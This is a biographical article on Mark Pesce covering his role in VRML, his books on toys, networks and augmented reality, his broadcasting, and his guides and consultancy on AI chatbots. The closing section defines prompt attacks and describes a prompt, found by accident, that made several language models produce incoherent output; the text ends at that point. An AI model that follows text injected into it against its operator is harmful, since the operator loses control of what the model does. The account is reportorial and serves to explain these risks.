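# Mark Pesce: From VRML to Writing about AI

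## Who is Mark Pesce, and how did he help create VRML?

Mark Pesce (born 1962) is an American-Australian engineer, author, teacher and broadcaster. He became known in the 1990s as one of the creators of VRML, the Virtual Reality Modeling Language, an early standard for putting 3D scenes on the web. Since the arrival of ChatGPT, he has written mainly about large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, which learn from text to predict what comes next. He began with guides for users and businesses, and in 2026 he published a series of papers on cheap machine cognition and its dangers.

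### Engineering before the web

Pesce entered the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in September 1980 and left in June 1982, without finishing his degree, to work in the computer industry. He and Ken Weiss wrote the firmware (the software built into a device) for the first SecurID, a card that shows a constantly changing code that its owner types to log on to a computer. Pesce gives the year as 1984 in *A Timeline of Mark's Career*. SIGGRAPH Asia's conference biography, *Mark Pesce*, dates the prototype to 1983, and both dates may well be right.

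In 1986 Pesce founded a small company, Literature Systems, to write a Macintosh program for hypertext, or documents that link to one another. His inspiration was Ted Nelson, who had long been planning a worldwide system of linked documents called Xanadu. Two years later Pesce joined Shiva Corporation, whose products let people dial in to an office network from home, and he wrote the program customers used to set up the equipment.

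In late 1990, Pesce read *Neuromancer*, William Gibson's novel about a computer network that people move through as if it were a place. According to ACM SIGGRAPH History Archives' *Mark D. Pesce*, a biography from a 1995 computer graphics conference, the novel led him to design a scheme for giving the real internet coordinates in space. His next company, Ono-Sendai, took its name from a manufacturer in the book and opened in June 1991 with the aim of bringing virtual reality into the home. Donahue's *Ono-Sendai Corporate Backgrounder* (1993) described a plan to develop headsets, sensors and software that worked with the television, and to license them to electronics companies.

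The company's actual product was the sensor. A virtual reality headset must detect which way its wearer is facing to draw the right view, and existing devices needed a desktop or a carefully aimed light beam to do this. *Sourceless orientation sensor*, by Donahue, Pesce and colleagues, describes a device that needs no such outside reference. Like a compass, its magnetometer uses the Earth's magnetic field to find the direction of the head. A small sphere half full of liquid, with a lamp on one side and four light detectors on the other, measures tilt. When the head tilts, the liquid stays level, so the lamp's beam meets its surface at an angle and bends. One detector then receives more light and the opposite one less, and the difference between their voltages gives the tilt. A clear disc floating in the liquid keeps it from sloshing.

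Ono-Sendai showed an early version to Sega around October 1992, and Sega Retro's *Sega VR* records that Sega agreed to pay for a better one. Sega wanted it for Sega VR, a headset for its Genesis games console. Video Game History Foundation's *Sega VR Revived* reports that the tracking could be made for about a dollar, which let Sega aim for a $200 price when virtual reality arcade machines could cost well over $10,000. Sega unveiled the headset in 1993 but never released it, saying the virtual world was so realistic that players might hurt themselves moving about in it. The foundation thinks the more likely reason was a warning from the Stanford Research Institute about headaches and dizziness, especially in children. Sega of America's former chief executive has since confirmed that this warning weighed heavily in the decision.

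Pesce left Ono-Sendai in 1993, according to Planetwork's *Mark Pesce*, and the company went bankrupt. Its trustee transferred the patent rights to Virtual I/O, and the US patent office granted *Sourceless orientation sensor* on 11 June 1996. Biographies often overstate slightly by calling the sensor Pesce's invention and naming Sega as its user. Five people share the patent, and the product never reached shops.

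### Labyrinth and the Geneva meeting

Pesce saw Mosaic, the program that first made the web popular by showing pictures and text together, at a graphics conference in the summer of 1993. That year Tony Parisi, a software engineer who specialised in user interfaces, moved from New England to San Francisco and looked Pesce up through mutual friends. In UploadVR's *Flashback*, a 2015 interview, Parisi recalls that Pesce proposed adding 3D graphics to the web, arguing that PCs could now draw them, though Parisi says they "really couldn't" at the time.

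They built a prototype anyway in early 1994 and called it Labyrinth. *Read VRML News Yet?*, a profile from the period, credits Parisi with writing it. Peter Kennard also worked on the project. In *The origins of the 3D web*, Pesce still offers a 282-kilobyte copy from 1995 for download, along with the model they used to demonstrate it, a yellow banana on a black background.

Pesce, Kennard and Parisi set out the theory behind Labyrinth in *Cyberspace*. They argued that people navigate space far better than a mass of symbols, so the whole web should have a single shared geography. Every place in it would have a numerical address, built from 32-bit units that a program could string together for finer resolution. The core of their "Cyberspace Protocol" was a function, f(s) → a, where s is a region of space and a is the internet address of a computer that supplies its contents. A person's viewer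 would call this function repeatedly as the person moved, to find out what lay ahead. The idea resembles the domain name system, which turns a website's name into a machine's address, but it looks up places instead of names. VRML never adopted the protocol. The simpler part of Labyrinth that survived was a scene containing objects, some of which are links.

The paper was for the first World Wide Web conference, held in Geneva in May 1994. Dave Raggett of Hewlett-Packard had a similar idea. In *Extending WWW to support Platform Independent Virtual Reality*, he proposed a format called VRML, with the M standing for "markup", as it does in HTML, the language of ordinary web pages. Raggett and Tim Berners-Lee, the web's inventor, held an informal session on the subject. Pesce and Parisi could afford only one plane ticket, so Pesce went alone. As Parisi tells it, Pesce stood up, announced that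 the two of them had already done it, and showed the banana spinning on a PC. Clicking on it opened a web page. Parisi was not in the room, and *The Virtual Reality Modeling Language Version 1.0 Specification* (Bell, Parisi and Pesce, 1995) gives a less dramatic account, in which several people described such projects and agreed that they needed a common language.

### From prototype to specification

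After Geneva, Pesce and the programmer Brian Behlendorf set up a mailing list on the servers of *Wired* magazine. It had more than a thousand members within a week. Pesce, as moderator, promised a draft specification by the autumn conference, five months away, and the members agreed that they could meet this deadline only by adapting something that already existed. *VR*, a history of the effort, lists seven candidates. One was the format Pesce and Parisi had written for Labyrinth, and another came from Marc de Groot, a co-inventor of the Ono-Sendai sensor. The members voted instead for the file format of Open Inventor, a 3D graphics toolkit from the workstation maker Silicon Graphics.

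Open Inventor grew out of a project that Rikk Carey and Paul Strauss started at Silicon Graphics in 1989. Gavin Bell, an engineer on the toolkit, saw that it suited the web and wrote the proposal. According to *The Annotated VRML 97 Reference* (Carey and Bell, 1997), Bell kept the fundamental elements of the format, left out the difficult ones, added two features for the web, and based the text on the Inventor manual. Parisi, Carey and other engineers helped revise it. The group presented the specification in Chicago in October 1994, on schedule. Silicon Graphics then gave away a parser, code that reads the files, which spared other programmers much of the work of writing a viewer. In *Detector and Event Display*, Hrivnac (1995) counted more than ten VRML browsers and over a hundred sites by September 1995.

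### Who deserves the credit

Biographies of Pesce disagree about who invented VRML. NOOPS's *Mark Pesce*, a profile from a venture he co-founded, introduces him as "Inventor of VRML" but then names Parisi and Bell as collaborators. Integrity 20's *Mark Pesce* names Parisi and Gavin Andresen, the chief scientist of the Bitcoin Foundation, as co-inventors. On his Labyrinth page, Pesce thanks "Gavin Bell (Andresen)", so Bell and Andresen are the same man, who worked on VRML as Bell and on Bitcoin as Andresen.

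The best evidence on the rest is the 1995 specification. Its title page lists Bell, Parisi and Pesce in that order, with Pesce as "VRML List Moderator", and in the acknowledgements Pesce himself calls Parisi and Bell its "final authors". ACM SIGGRAPH History Archives' *Gavin Alexander Bell*, a biography from the same year, describes Bell as one of three primary authors. In *A Short History of VRML 2.0*, Chris Marrin, another Silicon Graphics engineer, says that VRML was not Pesce's baby, or Silicon Graphics' either. Bell, Carey and Marrin all had an interest in how much credit their employer received, but Pesce himself gave much the same account.

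Pesce is therefore rightly called a co-creator of VRML. He had the idea of a 3D web that led to Labyrinth, took it to Geneva, and gathered and drove the community that produced the standard. Parisi did much of the programming and co-wrote the specification. Bell turned an existing format into the language, and Raggett came up with the name, though the group later changed "markup" to "modeling".

### How a VRML file works

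A VRML file is plain text that describes a scene. This one, in version 1.0, contains a red ball that acts as a link:

```
#VRML V1.0 ascii
WWWAnchor {
  name "garden.wrl"
  Material { diffuseColor 1 0 0 }
  Translation { translation 3 0 1 }
  Sphere { radius 2 }
}
```

The first line identifies the file type. The rest consists of nodes, the building blocks of the language, each with its settings in curly brackets. `Sphere` creates a ball with a radius of two metres. `Material` sets its colour as amounts of red, green and blue, so `1 0 0` is pure red. `Translation` moves the ball three metres to the right and one metre towards the viewer. `WWWAnchor`, as a guide from TU Wien explains, links its contents to a web address. Here the address is another VRML file, so clicking the ball takes the visitor to another world. The address could also be an ordinary web page.

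When someone opens such a file, the web browser fetches it and passes it to a VRML viewer, which reads the nodes from top to bottom and draws the result. In version 1.0 the order matters, because a colour or position applies to whatever follows it. If the `Material` line came after `Sphere`, the ball would no longer be red. A node called `Separator` keeps the settings in one part of a scene from affecting the rest, and `WWWInline` loads part of a scene from another file, much as a web page loads a picture.

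The design suited slow connections. The scene above takes fewer than 150 characters, and the visitor can walk around the ball without downloading anything more, but the visitor's computer has to do all the drawing.

Nothing in a VRML 1.0 world could move. Bell and colleagues left out behaviour deliberately because they had five months, and they reasoned that programmers would argue for months or years over a real programming language but not over the syntax for describing polygons. Leaving it out also made viewers much easier to write. They promised behaviour for version 2.

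### Version 2.0 and the fight over it

In the autumn of 1995, Pesce and other long-standing contributors formed the VRML Architecture Group to produce the second version of VRML. They planned to write it themselves, but others were doing so much good design work that they decided to guide the process and approve the result instead. Weeks before the first VRML conference, in December 1995, Microsoft proposed a rival, ActiveVRML, based on an abstract branch of programming that few people on the mailing list understood. Its main competitor was Moving Worlds, from Silicon Graphics, Sony and the developer Mitra, which more than thirty companies had endorsed by the time of the vote. In that vote, 74 per cent named Moving Worlds as their favourite and 92 per cent rated it suitable.

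NOOPS credits Pesce's group with convincing Microsoft, Netscape, Silicon Graphics, Sun and Sony to adopt VRML. That is only loosely true. Silicon Graphics and Sony wrote the winning design, and Microsoft wrote the losing one, though it later shipped Parisi's viewer, WorldView, with Internet Explorer. The Silicon Graphics viewer ran inside Netscape's browser, and the specification defined interfaces for two languages, one of them Sun's Java. Pesce's own part was to keep an open process going in which such large rivals accepted a public vote. The process nearly failed in June 1996, when the Silicon Graphics authors cut an out-of-date appendix on Java and some members took this for a plot. Marrin thought the community came close to breaking up. The Silicon Graphics authors put the appendix back, and Sony agreed to update it.

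Version 2.0, released in August 1996, added movement, sound and interaction by letting nodes send messages to one another. To make a ball roll, an author adds a node that sends a signal as time passes, a second node that turns each moment into a position, and a `ROUTE` statement that carries the position to the ball. Other sensors respond to a visitor's approach or to a click. For more complicated behaviour, such as checking a lock's combination, the author can attach a short program in Java or JavaScript. Authors can also define new kinds of node from existing ones and reuse them. Version 2.0 still had no standard for worlds shared by several people, although many on the list had read *Neuromancer* and wanted them. Marrin's team had built a shared world in under three weeks for a 1995 trade show, and concluded that the technology was not ready to standardise.

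The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) took up VRML 2.0 as a committee draft at a meeting in Kyoto in July 1996. After revisions in April 1997, it became an international standard that year under the name VRML97.

### Why it did not become the everyday web

In 1997 Carey and Bell reported that many people expected three-dimensional worlds to replace the flat computer desktop within a decade. By the spring of 1998 VRML had almost dropped out of sight, according to the introduction to *Mark Pesce*, an interview by Paul Schindler and Stewart Cheifet. Pesce told them it was not dead but finding its niche.

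Parisi's explanation begins with the equipment. Most people reached the internet through a modem, and most PCs had no special chip for 3D graphics, so they drew them slowly and crudely. Browsers could not display VRML without a separate viewer, which users had to install. Even Internet Explorer users, who got the WorldView viewer on the same disk, had to press a button to install it. There was also very little VRML content to view. The few people who could build real-time 3D scenes worked on games and knew nothing about web publishing, while web developers were still learning to make pages.

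Equipment cannot be the whole reason, though. By Parisi's count, about ten million PCs had WorldView installed, so VRML had a large potential audience. The critic Clay Shirky argued in March 1998 that VRML had no particular purpose, and that its designers therefore had no basis for choosing between detail and speed. The shooting game *Quake* ran well because its makers knew what it was for. Parisi's later career partly supports Shirky's argument. In the 2000s, when broadband and graphics cards were common, Parisi started another company to put virtual worlds in the browser. It attracted about a million users but was not making money when the 2008 recession cut off investment, and Microsoft bought it in 2010. However, its software still needed a plug-in, which may also have limited its success.

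Business decisions ended VRML's remaining momentum. Silicon Graphics sold its VRML division in 1998 to Platinum Technology, which also bought Parisi's company the following year. Computer Associates then took over Platinum and did nothing with the Silicon Graphics software.

VRML's direct successor is X3D, also an ISO standard, which the VRML Consortium developed after renaming itself the Web3D Consortium. VRML is still used to move 3D models between design programs. 3D came to the ordinary web through WebGL, a standard that lets a page use the computer's graphics hardware directly, without a plug-in. Parisi wrote two books about WebGL and helped edit glTF, a newer file format for the scenes WebGL draws.

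## What did he write, teach and broadcast before he turned to AI?

Pesce wrote his first book while he and others were still finishing version 1.0 of VRML. *VRML: Browsing and Building Cyberspace* (1995) explained the file format, the viewers and the graphical tools for making scenes, and a tutorial covered building 3D objects and putting them on the web. Its CD-ROM held ready-made objects, a file converter and viewing software. A trade listing titles the book *Virtual Reality Mark-up Language Internet Toolbox* and gives its audience as professional and scholarly. A designer who worked on the cover calls it the first book on the subject on the page Kevcom's *VRML*.

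Pesce also had environmental reasons for writing it. In June 1996 he told Bruce Damer, in *An Interview with Mark Pesce, The Father of VRML*, that he was a "radical ecologist", and that on the book's first page he had called cyberspace the pre-eminent environment for managing the planet. He said people could stop a polluter if they could see the pollution happening. He had already made WebEarth, an interactive model that showed the Earth in real time. He also admitted that a system for watching everything resembled the panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates can never tell whether a guard is looking at them. He left it to the next generation to find the balance between the two.

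Pesce then wrote two more books on VRML. VRML had faded by 1999, when Brian Bramer reviewed the first book for programmers in *VRML Flying Through the Web*. He gave it one star and pointed out that it surveyed viewers and applications but did not cover programming.

### *The Playful World*

Pesce's best-known book before his AI work is about toys. *The Playful World: How Technology Is Transforming Our Imagination* came out in October 2000 and opens with the Furby, a small furry robot that had been the craze of Christmas 1998. According to the Computer History Museum's *How Old Is Your Furby?*, the toy responded to touch, light and sound, and an electric motor moved its eyes, mouth and ears. It first spoke an invented language, Furbish, and used more English as its owner played with it.

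Pesce starts from the work of the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, who held that children are not born knowing, for example, that objects continue to exist when out of sight, and must learn this by acting on the world. Pesce concludes that children experiment through play, with toys as their equipment. A traditional doll does nothing until a child imagines a personality for it, whereas a Furby makes demands and reacts to what the child does. He argues that children who experiment on toys like the Furby will come to see the world as "vital, intelligent, and infinitely transformable".

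He then argues that they will be right, because the world is changing in the same way as the toys. Ellen McCarty quotes him in *I play, therefore I am* as saying that children's relationships with their toys will carry over to cars, refrigerators and televisions that react to their users. Adults may find this disorienting, but children will already have "an intuitive understanding of robotics".

Pesce uses each toy in the book to introduce a larger technology. The Furby and the robot doll My Real Baby introduce robotics and artificial intelligence. He uses Lego Mindstorms, a kit for building programmable robots, to introduce nanotechnology (engineering matter at the scale of molecules), and the PlayStation 2 to introduce virtual reality. He expects these technologies to merge with the web into a single wave of change. He follows an imaginary "millennial child" who raises a robot baby to adulthood,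 saves the planet after playing an environmental simulation, and becomes a molecular engineer after playing with a nanotechnology toy.

Swaine (2000), in *Childhood's End*, a column for the programmers' magazine *Dr. Dobb's Journal*, traced these ideas to Piaget, the computing educator Seymour Papert and Sherry Turkle, who studies people's relationships with computers. Turkle had reported in 1984 that young children had trouble deciding whether electronic toys much simpler than Furbies were alive. She and a colleague, Ms. Audley, later watched children aged five to ten play with Furbies at after-school centres around Boston, and sent some of the toys home with diaries for the families to fill in. The press report *As Robot Pets and Dolls Multiply, Children React in New Ways* describes the early results, in which children asked whether a Furby was alive often decided that it was alive "in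 a Furby kind of way".

That is good evidence for Pesce's claim that children put such toys in a category of their own, but it doesn't show that they extend the category to refrigerators or keep it as adults. Researchers could find that out only by following the children for years.

Another problem with the Furby as a teacher is that it only imitated learning. Scott (2023) analysed 130 North American news stories from the toy's first two years and found that accurate descriptions of it as imitating machine learning were about as common as mistaken references to AI. This does not undermine Pesce's point about how children treat the toy, since a convincing imitation is enough for that. But it weakens his claim that such toys teach an intuitive understanding of robotics, because a child who believed she had taught her Furby English had learned something false about the machine.

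Critics were attacking smart toys before the book appeared. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Toys of the future spark yearning for the past*, one complained that the toys left little to children's imaginations, and a Tokyo psychologist worried about a talking doll that did not react when its owner hit it. Pesce defended the toys against this kind of criticism, predicting that robot companions would teach loyalty, sensitivity and trust, and help parents raise more caring people.

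The reviewers liked how Pesce presented his ideas more than the argument itself. In Salon's *Computer toy joy* (2000), the reviewer praised his research and his gift for explaining difficult ideas, but called the overall picture "a fragile vision" assembled from loosely related breakthroughs, toys and art projects. The reviewer found that Pesce refused to consider what might go wrong, apart from a moment on nanorobots that run amok and consume the world. The reviewer asked, for instance, what would happen to children whose parents couldn't afford these gadgets if they really did build better minds. Michael Rosen-Molina disagreed in the UCLA student newspaper. *Author looks at impact of technology on toys today* (2000) describes Pesce's optimism as "tempered by reality" and notes his fear that constant novelty would deprive children of the stability their parents had enjoyed.

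The harshest review came from Kirkus Reviews, which called *The Playful World* "Appealing but not convincing". The reviewer found almost no factual evidence and no discussion of economics in the book, and objected that a child cannot learn empathy from a toy that, unlike a sibling or a pet, can be switched off. The reviewer also thought Pesce naive for writing that a computer and a phone line made him nearly as well equipped as someone in the Library of Congress, when libraries were putting only a tiny part of their holdings online.

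Kirkus was right about the evidence. The point about empathy is weaker than it looks, because the Tamagotchi, the virtual pet that came before the Furby, died if its owner neglected it. On libraries, Pesce's forecast has held up better than the objection to it, but the reviewer's other point, that students would still have to judge what they found, has held up best. Household objects that listen and respond did arrive, as smart speakers and connected appliances. It's unclear whether Furbies prepared anyone for them, since many adults who never owned a Furby seem to use them without difficulty.

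### From networks to augmented reality

By 2008 Pesce was much less cheerful. At that year's Personal Democracy Forum in New York, many in the audience were dazzled by what online networks had done for Barack Obama's campaign. Pesce warned them that tightly connected groups would gain enormous power and use it against one another. The organiser who invited him, now a friend, recalls the speech in *The Future of Reality*, published in the newsletter The Connector. Pesce called his subject "hyperpolitics" and wrote two books about the social and political effects of such networks, *Hyperpolitics* and *The Next Billion Seconds* (a little under 32 years).

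*Augmented Reality: Unboxing Tech's Next Big Thing* began as a response to a 2017 speech by Mark Zuckerberg. According to a review by the blogger quippe, Pesce first wrote an essay for the Australian magazine *Meanjin* and then expanded it. Augmented reality lays digital images over a person's view of the world, ideally through a pair of glasses. To put an image in the right place, the glasses must track the wearer's location, gaze and surroundings.

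Pesce's main warning is that glasses meeting those three requirements are surveillance equipment, aimed at the wearer and everyone nearby, and that the company behind them can use the data they collect to choose what the wearer sees next. "Once they read us, they use what they've read to write upon us," he writes, in a passage that Jon Jaehnig quotes in ARPost's *Book Review*. Pesce's chief example is Pokémon Go, a phone game in which players hunt for virtual creatures in real places. In July 2016 it drew unruly crowds to a park in Rhodes, a Sydney suburb. Businesses could pay to attract players to their premises, and players mapped the world for the game's maker, Niantic, for free.

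His remedy is a public registry, modelled on the domain name system, that would give whoever owns or controls a place the right to decide what digital information others attach to it. He wants laws, regulators and technical standards to back it, because he does not expect companies to restrain themselves. One drawback is that a business could presumably use that right to keep criticism off its own building.

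Jaehnig complained that Pesce overlooked people already working on safeguards, among them the Open AR Cloud Association and the XR Safety Initiative. This is a fair criticism of the book's coverage, but it weakens the argument less, because such groups cannot compel the large companies Pesce is worried about. Jaehnig wanted more about the people averting the dangers, whereas the reviewers of 2000 had mostly wanted more about the dangers themselves. Pesce had already described the same trade-off between seeing and spying to Damer in 1996.

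Pesce's confidence about timing did not change. On his own page for *Augmented Reality*, he says the technology will transform daily life for nearly everyone "within this decade".

### How many books?

Biographies of Pesce disagree about the number. These eight came out before 2023:

| Year | Title | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | *VRML: Browsing and Building Cyberspace* | Introduction to VRML |
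| 1996 | *VRML: Flying Through the Web* | VRML viewers and applications |
| 1997 | *Learning VRML: Design for Cyberspace* | Designing in VRML |
| 2000 | *The Playful World* | Interactive toys and children |
| 2003 | *Programming DirectShow and Digital Video* | Microsoft's video software, for programmers |
| 2009 | *Hyperpolitics: Power on a Connected Planet* | Politics and online networks |
| 2011 or 2012 | *The Next Billion Seconds* | Society and online networks |
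| 2020 | *Augmented Reality* | Augmented reality and its risks |

Earlier counts of his books match this list. McCarty called *The Playful World* his fourth book, and a profile on the ideas website Edge, from about 2008, credits him with five. *Hyperpolitics* is the least certain entry, because only SIGGRAPH Asia mentions it, but SIGGRAPH's 2021 biography credits him with eight books, and the list reaches eight only if *Hyperpolitics* is included. The publisher's catalogue dates *Augmented Reality* to November 2020, though many people give 2021 because it went on sale that January. The Australian Institute of Company Directors credits Pesce with eleven books, which is two more than the known titles, even including his later guide to ChatGPT.

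### Teaching

Pesce had no degree, but by 1996 he was teaching VRML at the University of California, Santa Cruz and San Francisco State University, where he later created a certificate programme in 3D arts. In 1995 he had taught *VRML*, a course with Hardenbergh and Bell at the SIGGRAPH computer graphics conference, on the language's background and how to use version 1.0. He also planned "VRML University", a free 24-week online course.

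In 1998 he became founding chair of the graduate programme in interactive media at the University of Southern California's film school. SIGGRAPH Asia says he arrived in 1997 as a visiting professor, which may be the same appointment or an earlier one. By late 2000 he was on leave to write full time. The programme has continued for more than two decades since he left.

He moved to Sydney in 2003 to set up a similar programme at the Australian Film Television and Radio School. As senior lecturer in emerging media and interactive design from January 2004 to January 2006, he taught postgraduates how to produce, distribute and promote their work digitally. He then founded a consultancy, FutureSt, whose clients included the telephone company Telstra and the travel publisher Lonely Planet.

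Since then his main university connection has been an honorary appointment at the University of Sydney, at first in its digital cultures programme. Such appointments are usually unpaid and give someone from outside the university a formal link with it, often in return for some lecturing or research. He has held a similar position at the University of Technology Sydney.

### Television, columns and podcasts

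Most Australians who recognise Pesce know him from *The New Inventors*, a Wednesday-evening programme on ABC television, the national public broadcaster. He was one of its judges for seven years, from 2005 until the programme ended. In each episode, three inventors demonstrated their work to a panel of judges, who questioned them and chose a winner. Viewers voted for their own favourite, and the best inventions of the year competed in a final. As a judge, Pesce had to look at an unfamiliar device and say in a few plain sentences whether it would work and who would want it. The job led to a second career as a public speaker.

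In 2008 he began writing opinion columns for the ABC's website, and in 2011 he described becoming an Australian citizen in one of them. He later became a columnist for The Register, an irreverent news site for computing professionals, where his monthly column has won several awards. By 2021 he also had a column in *IEEE Spectrum*, the magazine of the world's largest engineering society, and he later wrote for the Australian science magazine *Cosmos*.

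Pesce has also hosted two podcasts. *This Week in Startups Australia* covers new technology companies. *The Next Billion Seconds*, which shares its name with his book, features conversations about the future. In 2018 it won an award for best technical and scientific podcast. He and Tony Parisi also made a series called *A Brief History of the Metaverse*, about the shared virtual worlds they had hoped to build in the 1990s.

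### MooresCloud

In 2012 Pesce was experimenting with a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, when he realised that anyone with a web browser could control a light on his desk. He co-founded a company, MooresCloud, and within eight weeks its team had a working prototype of a lamp called Light, with 52 coloured LEDs, its own computer and a Wi-Fi connection. Peggy Nelson noted in *Let there be Light* (2012) that the software and hardware were open source, so owners could study and change them. The lamp was, in effect, one of the responsive household objects he had predicted in *The Playful World*.

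The company sought $700,000 on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. According to Crowdfund Insider, more than 1,900 people pledged about $275,000, but MooresCloud received none of it because Kickstarter pays out only when a campaign reaches its goal. The team admitted that it had set the target too high and got the price wrong, and also blamed a Kickstarter rule that stopped it from selling lamps in twos and threes. The company tried again on its own site, seeking $500,000. Pesce told Wallbank that the campaign would probably have reached a $200,000 goal within two weeks, and that he would "rather eat a bullet" than run another one.

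With money from private investors, the team put the same electronics into Holiday, a string of 50 lights that owners could control from a phone or program separately. The first customers received theirs just in time for Christmas 2013. In MetaFilter's *Holiday by MooresCloud* (2014), one of the company's directors listed things buyers had already made with it, including a scrolling text display and a monitor for computer networks. Co-founder Kate Carruthers told Rose Powell, in *Product development lessons from a start-up*, that the first production run had almost sold out. She had also found hardware far harder than software, because a badly made light could burn down a customer's house.

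MooresCloud had apparently closed by 2019, when a hobbyist wrote about turning a set of its lights into a seven-by-seven-pixel screen (Ecosyste.ms, *PlannedHoliday*, 2019).

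## How did he come to write about generative AI?

Pesce was writing about machine learning five years before ChatGPT appeared, but he was worried then about machines that chose what people saw rather than ones that generated text.

### Software that studies people

*The Last Days of Reality* (Pesce, 2017), the essay he later expanded into *Augmented Reality*, is mostly about Facebook. It opens with a leaked company document about reaching users as young as 14 when they felt "worthless" or "insecure". Pesce takes the document as a sign of four developments that reinforce one another: profitable fake news, software that models people's emotions, messages timed for when a person is easiest to sway, and augmented reality.

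The emotional modelling is the part closest to AI. Pesce says Facebook records each click and scroll, along with visits to other websites, and uses them to build a profile that simulates the user. Before showing someone a post, Facebook can query the profile to estimate their reaction. If the estimate is wrong and the person loses interest, the software adjusts the profile. Pesce compares this to AlphaGo, Google's program for the board game Go, which had just beaten the world's best player. He gets AlphaGo's training slightly wrong, since it started by learning from records of strong players' games, not by losing to average players. The comparison still works, because both systems improve by acting, measuring the result and adjusting.

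It is harder to show that such profiles can change anyone's mind. Pesce's best evidence is an experiment, published in 2014, in which Facebook and researchers from Cornell University altered the news feeds of nearly 700,000 users without telling them. People who saw fewer cheerful posts wrote fewer cheerful posts themselves, and the same was true of gloomy ones. Pesce concludes that Facebook had built a machine to manipulate mood "on a planetary scale", but this depends on the size of the effect, which he never gives. His case against Cambridge Analytica, a firm that aimed political advertising at individual voters, is weaker. He links the firm to the campaigns for Brexit and Donald Trump, which won against the odds, but they might have won without it.

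Some of this carried over to his writing on chatbots. In a May 2024 interview, Heavybit's *Ep. #17, How We Gather Our Thoughts with Mark Pesce*, he criticised Recall, a planned Microsoft feature that would repeatedly take screenshots of a PC so that its owner could search them later. He thought the stored screenshots would attract thieves. He also said he wanted to train a language model on his 290,000 tweets, so that it would reflect him and perhaps talk to other people. This resembles the simulated self he had warned about in 2017, except that Pesce, rather than Facebook, would own it.

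The essay does not anticipate software that writes, though, and it is much gloomier than his first book on AI, a beginner's manual.

### A manual for beginners

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and Pesce covered its rise in a three-part series on the podcast The Next Billion Seconds. One episode, *The Gunpowder Plot*, discussed LLaMA, a language model from Meta small enough to run on a phone, and whether such models were safe.

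Pesce wrote a book about chatbots because Microsoft was adding one, Copilot, to Windows. According to The Next Billion Seconds, he realised that billions of people would soon need help with it, and he wanted to give them "rules of the road" without the jargon. BCS, the British professional body for computing, published *Getting Started with ChatGPT and AI Chatbots*, a 104-page paperback, in 2023. One bookseller lists Grant Wright as a co-author, but BCS's page for the book has a biography only of Pesce.

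The book covers ChatGPT, Copilot and Google's Bard, and shows how differently they can answer the same question. Most of it teaches readers to write prompts, the requests that people type into a chatbot. On his page for the book, Pesce calls this "sweet-talking" the machine. One method is to give the chatbot a character and some context. Someone with a tax question might tell it to answer as an accountant whose client is a self-employed plumber. This helps because a language model predicts what should come next from everything already in the conversation, so a vague request leaves many possible responses. Another method, chain-of-thought prompting, is to ask the chatbot to work through a problem in steps. Each step becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next one, which often leads to a better answer than responding in a single step.

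Pesce put the chapter on security and privacy before the first chapter on prompts. He tells readers not to type anything into a chatbot that they would be unwilling to shout from a rooftop. In a later chapter on hallucinations, the false statements that chatbots confidently make, he tells readers to check facts and consult human experts. The book also has chapters on autonomous agents, which carry out a task over many steps with little human help, and on whether chatbots will take the reader's job.

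Google renamed Bard two months later, so the product names dated quickly, but the advice on prompts and checking applies to any chatbot. The rooftop rule is safe but so strict that a business following it could never ask a chatbot about a contract or a customer's complaint, the sort of work many businesses wanted help with.

### Wisely AI and its five risks

Companies in that position could hire Wisely AI, the consultancy Pesce founded with Drew Smith. ADAPT's *Wisely AI*, a directory entry, lists the firm's services as finding uses for generative AI, writing policies and procedures, and training managers and their teams. The firm's white paper, *De-Risking AI*, covers five risks: treating chatbots as people, malicious or copyrighted training data, false answers, loss of privacy or of control over where data goes, and prompt attacks. The firm had an interest in making these risks look serious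 because it sold advice on them, but they are real, and Pesce met several of them in his own work.

Pesce's warning against treating chatbots as people seems at odds with *The Playful World*, where he had welcomed toys that children regarded as nearly alive. But a child loses very little by thinking her Furby is fond of her. An employee who thinks of a chatbot as a trusted colleague may tell it secrets or accept its answers unchecked. When Rachel Chalmers, interviewing Pesce for Heavybit, asked whether language models could become sentient, he said no. His manual's advice to give a chatbot a character is useful, but it does little to discourage people from treating chatbots as people.

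Training data is a risk because a model learns from text collected in bulk, much of it from the web, where anyone can plant false or harmful text. The data also includes copyrighted work. Pesce told Chalmers he wanted models that were not copyright violations by design, though he acknowledged that lawyers were still arguing over what counted as a violation.

He had also found a copyright problem in what the models produce. In 2024, while writing a program for an intellectual property lawyer, he used GPT-4, then OpenAI's main model, to write some of the functions. After 45 years of programming, he could tell whether the code did what he needed. But he had to plan each function before asking for it, which he found less fun than his usual method of changing one thing at a time and running the program again.

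Then it occurred to him that nobody can hold copyright in code that has no human author. Companies were adding code from GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, to their products, and he thought this might turn the products into "Swiss cheeses", with holes that copyright did not cover. He put this to his client, who replied, "Mark, it's a mess." NetBSD, an open-source operating system project, had already banned AI-generated contributions, he said. The size of the holes depends on how much of the code programmers rewrite, since they can still claim copyright in what they add themselves.

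Pesce thought that hallucinations were probably inherent in the technology but that ambiguous prompts made them worse. He recommended asking a human expert whenever the user cannot judge the output. At the very least, he said, people should ask several models the same question and see whether they agree. This will catch a mistake that only one model makes, but not one that they all learned from the same sources.

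For privacy and data sovereignty (keeping data under the control of its owner and the laws of a chosen country), he favoured running models on one's own machine. In little more than an hour, he had built an example that used Whisper, OpenAI's freely available speech recognition model, to transcribe whatever his Macintosh's microphone picked up, and a second model to summarise the transcript as a meeting went on. Both ran on the Macintosh, so he didn't have to send the conversation to an AI company. This avoids the rooftop rule, at least for people who can set it up. Pesce wanted such tools to be open source and so easy that nobody would have to think about them.

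Even a business that avoided these risks might not find AI worth buying. In The Next Billion Seconds' *Always Imperfect*, a podcast series with Smith, Pesce says that their clients rarely found the available tools fit for purpose. The savings from automation had to cover the cost of the extra supervision that unreliable tools required. Pesce's claim about their clients is easier to believe because consultants have little to gain from making it, but the programme's notes do not give the number of clients or details of what they tried. By the time of the series, Pesce was speaking of his role in the firm in the past tense.

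### The "Kryptonite" prompt

Prompt attacks, the last risk in the white paper, use text to make a model do something its operator does not want. The text may come from the user or be hidden in a document the model reads. Pesce came across something similar by accident.

The program he was writing for the lawyer would send prompts to language models to help answer questions about copyright. To avoid paying for a test, he pasted one of these prompts into Microsoft's Copilot. By his account the request was perfectly normal, but Copilot's output became incoherent. The same thing happened when he tried again, and when he tried a model from the French company Mistral. Over the next couple of days he reproduced the fault in every model he tried except Anthropic's Claude.

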